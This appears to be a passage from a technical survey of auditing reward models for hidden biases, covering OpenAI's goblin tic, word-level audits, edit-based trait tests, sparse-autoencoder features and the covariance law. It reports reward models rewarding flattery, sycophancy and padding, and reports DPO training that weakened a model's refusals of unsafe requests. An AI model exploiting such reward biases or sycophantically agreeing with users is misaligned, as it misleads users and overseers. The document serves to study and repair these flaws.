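Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how much the two comparisons can differ. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that, for prompts containing "can you", about half its responses were good and mentioned "AI" often, while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair for a reward model. In 41 percent of the pairs only the better response contained "AI", and in 0.1 percent only the worse one did. But when responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

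The reward model learned to favour the word "AI" anyway. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a language model wrote two responses with similar content, one of which used "AI" often. The reward model scored that response higher in 76.9 percent of pairs, and its average reward was 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the other, a gap of about 0.6 points. Among responses sampled from the fine-tuned policy, the gap between those with and without the word was about 8.5 points, so most of it must come from differences in quality.

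Hahm and colleagues repeated both comparisons with four reward models that other groups had trained. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the "AI" version (%) | Mean score of samples with "AI" | Mean score of samples without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed pairs | 76.9 | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2 | −6.34 | −37.4 |
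| SARM | 13.8 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9 | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3 | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Four of the five reward models usually score "AI" lower, but an auditor who only split the samples by whether they contained the word would have concluded that all five favour it. Those four could still make the word more common. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of up to 16 sampled responses, the share of kept responses containing "AI" rose with the number of samples under every outside reward model, because the better responses happened to use the word.

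Reinforcement learning against the skewed reward model raised the share of responses with "AI" from 19 to 100 percent. In two other policies, where the word had no link to quality, the same kind of training raised the share only from 10.0 to 21.4 percent and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent. The reward model's own preference for the word was enough to make it more common, but most of the increase in the first case probably came from the link with quality.

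### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a word that ChatGPT came to favor. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

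The habit of mentioning goblins became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time the team found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

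The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3 percent of the time. That would be fairly convincing evidence if the reward had been chosen in advance, but less so if it was chosen because its result was the most striking of several.

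Because the audit also compared naturally written outputs, it could not separate a bonus for creatures from a bonus for playfulness in general. The reward was supposed to favour playful writing, and a goblin metaphor is playful, so either bonus could have produced the 76.2 percent. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and scoring the text again would have distinguished them. Both could have taught the model the word, but they call for different repairs. If the reward favoured playfulness, removing its preference for goblins might have led the model to overuse another playful image.

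The habit also spread beyond the personality that earned the reward. As mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The coupling between identical tokens would produce this pattern if the network represented the two contexts similarly, since an equal change in log-probability multiplies a rare word's frequency by the same factor in both. OpenAI calls this spread transfer and adds that developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for ordinary fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can enter the data for the next model, which then produces it more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

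OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause and already had other ways to learn the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

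### Could the comparison have come earlier?

The audit used outputs from training, after the habit had appeared. But the Nerdy reward must have existed before training, so the team could have used it to score the policy's responses then. Whether that would have revealed that the reward favored goblins depends on how often the policy already wrote about them.

Suppose a word appears in one response per thousand. In 80,000 samples, such as 64 responses to each of 1,250 prompts, it appears about 80 times. The average reward without the word is then almost exact, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about

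$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{80}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\sigma=0.5$, close to the value in the running example, the standard error is 0.056. A bonus of 0.5 lies nine standard errors above zero, but a bonus of 0.05 lies less than one above it and would be lost in the noise.

The word "goblin" may be rarer than that. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can produce rare behaviours on demand, puts the probability that a 300-word book review contains it at 1.1 in 10,000. At that rate, about nine of 80,000 samples would contain the word, and a bonus of 0.5 would be only three standard errors above zero. Telling the model to be playful would probably produce more examples, as would counting all creatures together.

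A difference of three standard errors would be enough to confirm a suspicion, but before training nobody had a reason to suspect goblins, so an auditor would have had to search the whole vocabulary. Among 50,000 words with no effect on the reward, about 1,100 would show differences more than two standard errors above zero by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5 percent, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.75 standard errors, which is a difference of 0.27 for words that appear 80 times.

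A second test on fresh data is more sensitive. The auditor can keep the 100 words with the largest differences, generate another 80,000 responses and test only those words. The threshold for the same 5 percent risk falls to 3.3 standard errors, or a difference of 0.18. Fresh data also gives a fairer estimate of each bonus, because words at the top of a long list are usually there partly by luck.

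If the policy tends to write "mischievous" near "goblin", both words may be associated with higher rewards in every test, even if only one of them raises the reward. More data can't identify which one does, so the auditor has to edit the responses to find out.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) combined a search, edits and fresh data to study Skywork-V2-8B, which led the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model read sampled responses with their rewards and proposed traits that might explain the higher scores. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove each trait, changing as little else as possible. A trait counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but made a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response. The search kept the most promising traits and tried variations of them.

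The surviving traits had to pass a test on held-out prompts, which used rewriting models from three companies and corrected for the number of traits tested. After a manual check, 17 traits remained. In a final test on unseen prompts, 13 of them clearly raised the reward, and the judge clearly disfavored 10 of those 13. The final test was worth running, since four traits that had passed every earlier filter did not clearly raise the reward.

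The confirmed biases included made-up quotations from officials and, on political questions, triple spaces between words. The triple spaces were found by luck, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to propose spelling errors. The reward model scored spelling errors lower, but variations on the idea led to repeated words and then to extra spacing, which raised the score. Comparing words in the original samples could not have revealed this bias.

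Wang and colleagues also ran a test much like the running example. They added a bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or "Certainly", added random noise, and checked whether the language model proposed that trait. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the trait was mattered more. The language model did best when a good share of the responses had the trait and a good share lacked it, though the estimates are rough because each setting had only ten attempts. In the unmodified Skywork model, affirmative phrasing lowered the reward by 0.48 on average, so a guess about how a trait affects the reward can get even the direction wrong.

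### Scoring every possible word

An auditor can score one-word responses directly, without waiting for the policy to produce them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

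The highest-scoring tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model included several spellings of "love", "wonder" and "hope". "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "Love" 4.28, so capitalisation alone changed the score. The lowest-scoring tokens included slurs, words for violent crimes, and "blacks", which scored −9.25. The researchers found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". They suggest that this came from training the models to penalise harmful text, in which such words are common. If so, the incentive was unintended, since nobody meant to penalise the groups themselves.

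Reward models with similar training ranked the tokens very differently, even when the models came from the same developer. Their scores distinguished more finely among good answers than among bad ones, and they overvalued frequent words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with ten open reward models, traced differences in values to the language models underlying the reward models. Auditing only the preference data would miss a bias that came from the language model.

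The ranking has no sampling error because the reward model scores each answer directly. However, it covers only one-word answers to one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the model scores the same words inside a sentence. For example, "goblin" would be a strange answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, but it could still fit well in a metaphor. Testing every token at one position in a real response would require scoring at least 128,000 versions of it, unless a gradient estimate such as DATC's narrowed the list first.

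Christian and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of reading the most likely answers from fine-tuned language models. These answers were mostly common words such as "The" and "A". The words a policy is most likely to write are not necessarily the ones the reward favours, so this approach can miss the reward's preferences.

### Editing one trait at a time

Testing for broader traits, such as flattery or a confident tone, takes more than inserting a word. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for known weaknesses, using edits that didn't change whether an answer was correct. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also preferred a wrong answer without such a hedge to the same answer with one.

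The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a correct one that a language model had stretched to about 477. An older reward model chose the correct solution at chance level when it was short but far more often when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct solution if it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

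An auditor can edit the prompt instead of the response. Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, by taking questions that each reward model could answer and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct answer also affected the scores.

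They tried to repair the models by finding the average difference in the network's last hidden state between examples with and without the trait, then removing that direction. This reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point from 70.1 percent. It failed for sycophancy because they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right. An edit can reveal that a reward model favours agreement, but the unwanted part of that preference may be hard to separate from the useful part.

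All these tests began with a weakness that someone had already thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the explainer, to propose the traits. It reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests a trait that might explain why one got a higher reward. Another model adds the trait to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both edited responses. The trait passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then trained the explainer with DPO to favor traits that passed over traits that failed.

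They tested the method on 300 new pairs, with three proposed traits for each. These are the success rates in percent for one target reward model, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer:

| Source of the proposed traits | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of traits | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Explainer before learning from edits | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
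| Explainer after learning from edits | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly improved the explanations, but more than half still failed at least one of the two tests. Even passing both isn't strong evidence, because about a quarter of the traits would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random. A trait should pass on many pairs before an auditor accepts it as an explanation.

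An edit can also mislead by changing more than the property it is meant to test. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and a poor response contradicts itself about whether they can. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The added sentence made the response more direct but also supplied a clear correct answer, so either change could have raised the score.

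Even a careful rewrite can change other features, such as rhythm or vocabulary, that may affect the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite a response and then rewrite the result. If the second rewrite reverses the change in the trait, an auditor can compare the two rewritten versions, and the effects of the rewriting model's style largely cancel.

Using 50 response pairs and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, He and colleagues identified six traits that could raise the reward without improving the answer, including padding, assertive wording and repetition of the user's own details. They added these traits to the worse responses in preference data and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those responses. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2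 percent, so less than a third of the improvement came from targeting the identified traits.

Methods that describe a reward model in broad terms can easily miss the effect of a single word. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to write grading rules that lead a language model to make the same choices as a reward model. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rules matched about 76 percent of its choices and showed that it favored confident answers that accept the user's premise. If the word "goblin" appears in one response per thousand, it occurs in at most two of every thousand pairs. A rule about goblins could then improve the match by at most 0.2 percentage points, which gives almost no incentive for the search to keep it.

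## Finding the concepts that a reward model or preference dataset credits

A reward model can give higher scores for a quality that no single word carries. Suppose it adds 0.5 for flattery, and a 200-token response is flattering throughout. Spread evenly, the bonus is 0.0025 per token. If the attribution method has a random error of 0.02 per token, none of the 200 tokens stands out, whereas a bonus of 0.5 for "Certainly" alone would be 25 times the error. Averaging each word's attribution across responses doesn't help much either, because the wording of flattery varies. One response may call the question brilliant, while another admires the user's patience.

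Adding up the credit on the right tokens helps. If the errors are independent, the total for the flattering response is 0.5 with an error of 0.28, and averaging the totals over 100 such responses reduces the error to 0.028. But to group those responses, the auditor needs a way to recognise flattery in any wording.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's hidden states contain information about such qualities, but in a form that is hard to read. The network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few *features*:

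$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the space of hidden states. TopK sets all but the $K$ largest activities to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions until $\hat h$ is as close to $h$ as possible. A typical autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, with one or two hundred active at a time.

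This restriction tends to produce features that people can name. *Position* (2025) explains that a dataset may cover many concepts, but a single sentence usually contains only a few. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

To find out how much a feature contributes to a reward, an analyst can set it to zero and score the response again. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all features at once:

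$$c_i \approx \sum_t z_{i,t}\,\big\langle d_i, \nabla_{h_t} r\big\rangle .$$

This applies P2T's straight-line approximation to features instead of tokens. The individual terms of the sum show at which tokens the feature mattered. Those may not be the tokens that caused the feature to activate, because a hidden state also reflects earlier text.

Rewriting a hidden state as features loses information. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how well features predict whether a language model will resist a cultural norm. A simple classifier using the full hidden state ranked a case of resistance above a case of compliance 78 percent of the time in a Llama model and 83 percent in a Gemma model. These figures fell to 72 and 79 percent with all the active features, and to 62 and 66 percent with the best single feature. An incentive could lie in the information that the features leave out.

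### Early findings in preference models

Researchers began by asking what feedback had taught a model. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* used sparse features of fine-tuned models to estimate the feedback implicit in their activations and compared the estimates with the true feedback.

In another early experiment, researchers examined the internals of a preference model, an older name for a reward model. The model was based on GPT-J, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. They then took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest difference in reward, used gradients to pick 300 promising features, and removed these one at a time.

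Many of the features that affected the reward were superficial. Removing one that responded to "I don't know" raised the reward of a preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for pieces of web addresses, including single slashes. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did telling users that they were right. Removing the responsible features usually closed only part of the gap in reward.

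Readers raised doubts that still apply to this kind of work. One asked whether using features was any better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess with edits, which the experiment had not compared. One of the researchers replied that features help to isolate an effect, because someone who deletes a phrase may also delete a full stop that affects the reward. Another reader wondered whether the preference model was really so crude or the method could reveal only its cruder behavior. A third pointed out that the test phrases were unlike ordinary responses, which the model might score more sensibly.

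### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made features part of the scoring itself. Their reward model, SARM, is one of those that usually scored "AI" lower in the matched pairs described earlier. It cuts a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, passes the hidden state of the last token through an autoencoder, and computes

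$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i .$$

Zhang and colleagues first train the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text. They then freeze it and train the weights $w_i$, together with the layers below, on 80,000 preference comparisons. Each feature contributes exactly $w_i z_i$ to the score. However, these contributions don't identify the words responsible, because SARM uses only the last token's features. Finding those words still requires gradients or edits.

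GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088. Another, labeled "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.00071. One of the three passages printed for it warns against ever asking for sensitive information by email, but another is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might increase this feature's activation with a stock closing line, and an auditor who read only the label would think the reward was for ethics.

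Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features give control over the score by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose on a safety dataset and hardly changed on an unrelated one. The formula makes the score rise wherever the feature is active, so the informative result is that the feature was mostly inactive on the unrelated dataset.

This transparency did not make the reward model worse. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 percent on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 percent for a conventional model with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4 percent. But SARM explains only its own scores, so developers can't use it to find out what an existing reward model rewards.

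### Features that separate safe from unsafe responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to examine both an existing reward model and the data behind it. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the hidden states. For each feature they added up its activity over all preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

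$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest differences, and 32 received the top rating.

The highest-ranked feature has $s_i = 0.59$, so it was more than 3.8 times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may respond to harm as a subject, which also comes up in refusals. An auditor who read only the description would conclude that the data rewards harmful content.

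Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to corrupt the data. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly the preferred response showed the safe features and lacked the unsafe ones, relative to the rejected response. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the top 5 percent and trained a new reward model. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the 3-billion-parameter model:

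| How they chose the 5 percent to swap | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest difference in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified the comparisons that taught safety without also selecting those that taught general quality. The experiment also gives some evidence that using features works better than reading the data directly. In a smaller model, swaps chosen using features lowered safety accuracy from 92.3 percent to 71.8, while swaps chosen using GPT-4o-mini's ratings lowered it only to 91.9.

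The benefit was smaller for repair, where removing the lowest-ranked 4 percent of comparisons raised the larger model's safety accuracy from 94.9 to 96.5 percent.

SARM and SAFER both worked better with autoencoders trained on the last token of each sentence than on every token. SARM scored 73.6 with last-token training and 71.5 with every-token training. After removing 4 percent of the data, SAFER's smaller model reached 94.2 percent with last-token training and 93.1 percent with every-token training. These differences are modest, but they would be expected if reward scores depend on qualities that build up over a sentence.

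A feature can separate good responses from bad ones even if it is unrelated to what makes them good. *SparseRM* (2025) listed the ten features of a Gemma model that best distinguished true from false answers on a truthfulness test. Only four concerned whether a statement was correct, and one of the others responded to concluding or summarising statements.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that such associations can reverse a reward model's preferences. The researchers appended a warning to the better of two answers and added a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. In one example, this made a reward model prefer the wrong date for the signing of the US Declaration of Independence. A classifier that used sparse features recognised reversed preferences much better than one that used raw hidden states. Suppressing the features most activated by the added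 text restored many correct preferences without retraining. But the researchers needed examples of answers altered this way to find those features.

### A reward as a product of concepts

If the incentive is already in the comparisons, an auditor can look for it before anyone trains a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to describe seven preference datasets, and finds that a small number of features explain most of the preferences that the full set can predict. The paper distinguishes what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If the two responses in a pair never differ in flattery, nobody can learn from the data whether annotators like it. An earlier version of this work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives a multi-paragraph layout with headers as an example of a concept that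 raters tend to favour.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, go further and connect such concepts to what training will do. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, an operation called an *exponential tilt*. Suppose that the reward is a sum of terms, each the logarithm of a classifier $c_i$ that measures how strongly the response shows concept $i$. The tilt then becomes a product:

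$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, opening with "Certainly" multiplies a response's weight under the best policy by $e^{0.5/0.5} = 2.7$, and a right answer multiplies it by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.4$. The first factor raises the probability of opening with "Certainly" from 20 to 40 percent. Subtracting the bonus for "Certainly" from the reward removes this factor and leaves the second unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept.

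The argument depends on the concepts being statistically independent. Suppose instead that the policy is right 70 percent of the time after "Certainly" and 45 percent after other openings. Even without the bonus, rewarding right answers would raise the probability of "Certainly" from 20 to 26 percent. And if an auditor's classifier for "Certainly" also responded to politeness in general, subtracting its score would penalise every polite response.

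### Searching Dolci for rewarded concepts

Bhalla and colleagues applied this idea to Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 comparisons that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the hidden states of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions from example responses, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Autoencoders often split one concept into many narrow features, so the researchers sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 groups.

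For each comparison, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 percent of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one. The reverse counts as −1, and anything else as zero. The comparison's score for a concept is the average over that concept's group of features. If four of a group's ten features count as +1 and one as −1, the score is +0.3.

The researchers also sorted the comparisons into 512 clusters by subject, using the features active in either response, whichever one the annotators preferred. Had they used the differences between preferred and rejected responses, the clusters would have contained the very pattern that they wanted to test for. For each concept and cluster, they compared the average score inside the cluster with the average outside it:

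$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{in}} - \bar u_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{test statistic} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores and $n$ the number of comparisons. This is Welch's test for a difference between two averages. Comparing with the rest of the data instead of with zero matters because preferred responses may be longer, which would make almost any feature look rewarded.

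If annotators favoured flattery equally on every subject, the comparison would miss that preference, because the averages inside and outside each cluster would be the same and $\Delta$ would be zero. The public viewer from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, also displays the raw difference between preferred and rejected responses, which would still show the preference.

The search could also miss a single highly rewarded word. By default, the viewer hides groups with fewer than ten features, and a word like "Certainly" might have only one or two. The simple comparison of rewards with and without each word works better in that case.

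With 814 concepts and 512 clusters, there are more than 400,000 combinations to test, so false alarms are an even bigger problem than in a search for single words. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only the combinations whose $\Delta$ had the same sign in both halves, but half of all coincidences would pass that check. Ranking the remaining combinations by the smaller of their effects in the two halves is a stronger safeguard, and people then read the examples. The results are best treated as hypotheses, though overall they closely matched the changes after training.

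A second version of the search groups prompts by the concepts they contain and looks for response concepts that the annotators favoured on those prompts in particular. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones. In Dolci, it found comparisons that rewarded sycophantic answers to speculative physics questions, dubious fan fiction, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and links, mostly invented, on sensitive topics.

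The most serious finding was that in some Dolci comparisons, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO training on this data, the Llama model did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It refused one unsafe request before this training but largely followed it afterwards, with disclaimers. *Where do LLM values come from*, a separate study of Olmo 3, also found that DPO made the model less safe, while supervised fine-tuning made it safer.

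Part of the change was welcome, since the model also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO. The data seems to have discouraged refusals in general, and a single average refusal rate could not have separated the good effect from the bad one.

### Four ways to remove a rewarded habit

To test whether they could stop a model from learning a known habit, Bhalla and colleagues planted five: weaving goblins into explanations (much like the habit OpenAI had to remove), cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each habit, they altered 5 percent of the prompts in Dolci's preference data, using GPT-4.1-mini to write a preferred response that showed the habit and a neutral rejected one.

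They also had to rewrite about 5 percent of the supervised fine-tuning examples. With both changes, half of the model's responses on a set of benchmark tasks mentioned goblins. Without the rewritten examples, the model would have learned the habit only under more aggressive DPO settings that damaged its other abilities. A concept can therefore clearly separate preferred from rejected responses and still have little effect if the policy hardly ever produces it to begin with.

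The researchers tried four remedies:

| Remedy | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Tokens or whole examples that show the habit drop out |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the habit |
| Activation steering | The hidden states move towards the habit |
| Reward shaping | The reward loses a multiple of the habit's score |

Inoculation prompting and steering aim to keep the model from learning the habit permanently by encouraging it during training. If the prompt already asks for goblins, that request accounts for the goblins in the preferred response, so training is less likely to make them a permanent tendency. After training, the developers remove the instruction or stop steering.

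The strength of the effect depends on how much more likely the added instruction $P$ makes a response:

$$A(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x, P) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This is the same comparison that hindsight methods make when they add an outcome to the prompt. For steering, the steered model takes the place of the prompted one. The DPO loss for a comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(y_w) - S_\theta(y_l) + \lambda\,[A(y_w) - A(y_l)]\big).$$

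At the start of training, the two $S_\theta$ terms are equal, so without the added term the comparison has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. If the added term is 2, the weight falls to 0.12. This lower weight applies to every token of both responses, so the model also learns less from whatever else made the preferred response better.

All four remedies could reduce the planted habits substantially, but removing tokens was less reliable than the other three for broad habits such as formality. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states for each habit, scored every token along it, and removed the words that scored above a threshold. The same scores identified whole responses with the habit almost perfectly, with an F1 score of at least 0.96 out of 1 for all five habits. But deleting the most overconfident words from a response still left enough of the tone for the model to learn it.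 A lower threshold might have caught more, but it would also have removed more useful text. A map of token credit that highlights only the highest-scoring tokens can likewise miss a habit that is spread across the whole response.

Token filtering worked much better for formatting, which does occur at particular tokens. DPO on the unaltered data made the model use more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward were the best ways of returning these to their earlier rates, but a correction aimed at one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Corrections based on sparse features were more selective but weaker, perhaps because the autoencoder had separate features for bold type in different contexts and the correction missed some of them.

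Reward shaping was the most consistent remedy for the weakened safeguards across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering can only remove an unwanted signal from the data, while reward shaping with a larger $\lambda$ can push the model beyond where it started. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred responses towards refusal also did poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the models after training. Steering the rejected responses worked better, since these contained the refusals that the training discouraged.

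The habits tied to particular kinds of prompt were the hardest to remove. Even with the best remedy for each, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. After the researchers deleted the comparisons containing dubious fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. General sycophancy was also high before DPO began, and reward shaping barely changed it, even at strengths that lowered the model's benchmark scores.

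## Whether credit measured before training predicts what the policy learns

An auditor who has found that a reward favours a word still needs to know whether training will make the word more common. If the reward includes a KL penalty, the auditor can predict this with a short formula, using samples from the untrained policy and their scores.

### The covariance law

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Let $g$ be 1 for responses with a given feature, such as the word "Certainly", and 0 for all others. The average of $g$ is the feature's frequency, and under the best policy it is

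$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Subtracting the original frequency leaves a covariance under the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,\,r).$$

The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is then close to $1+r/\beta$ and $Z$ is close to 1. For a feature with frequency $p$, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward with and without the feature. The same covariance determines what remains after cancellation in a GRPO batch.

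For "Certainly" the covariance is $0.2\times0.8\times0.5=0.08$, so at $\beta=0.5$ the law predicts a rise of 0.16. The exact rise is 0.205, from 20 to about 40 percent of responses. For right answers the covariance is 0.25. These are the predicted and exact rises at three penalty strengths:

| $\beta$ | "Certainly", predicted | "Certainly", exact | Right answer, predicted | Right answer, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
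| 5 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.205 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 6.25 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the prediction is too low for the word and too high for right answers. At $\beta=0.04$, the predicted rise of 2.0 is impossible for a frequency, and only the prediction's sign is still useful.

The same argument works at a single prefix $s$. To first order, the probability of the next token $a$ changes by

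$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[V(s,a)-V(s)\big],$$

which is the token's probability times its value credit, divided by $\beta$. For "Certainly" the product is $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ again. A map of value credit, multiplied by the policy's own probabilities, is therefore already a forecast of which tokens will become more likely.

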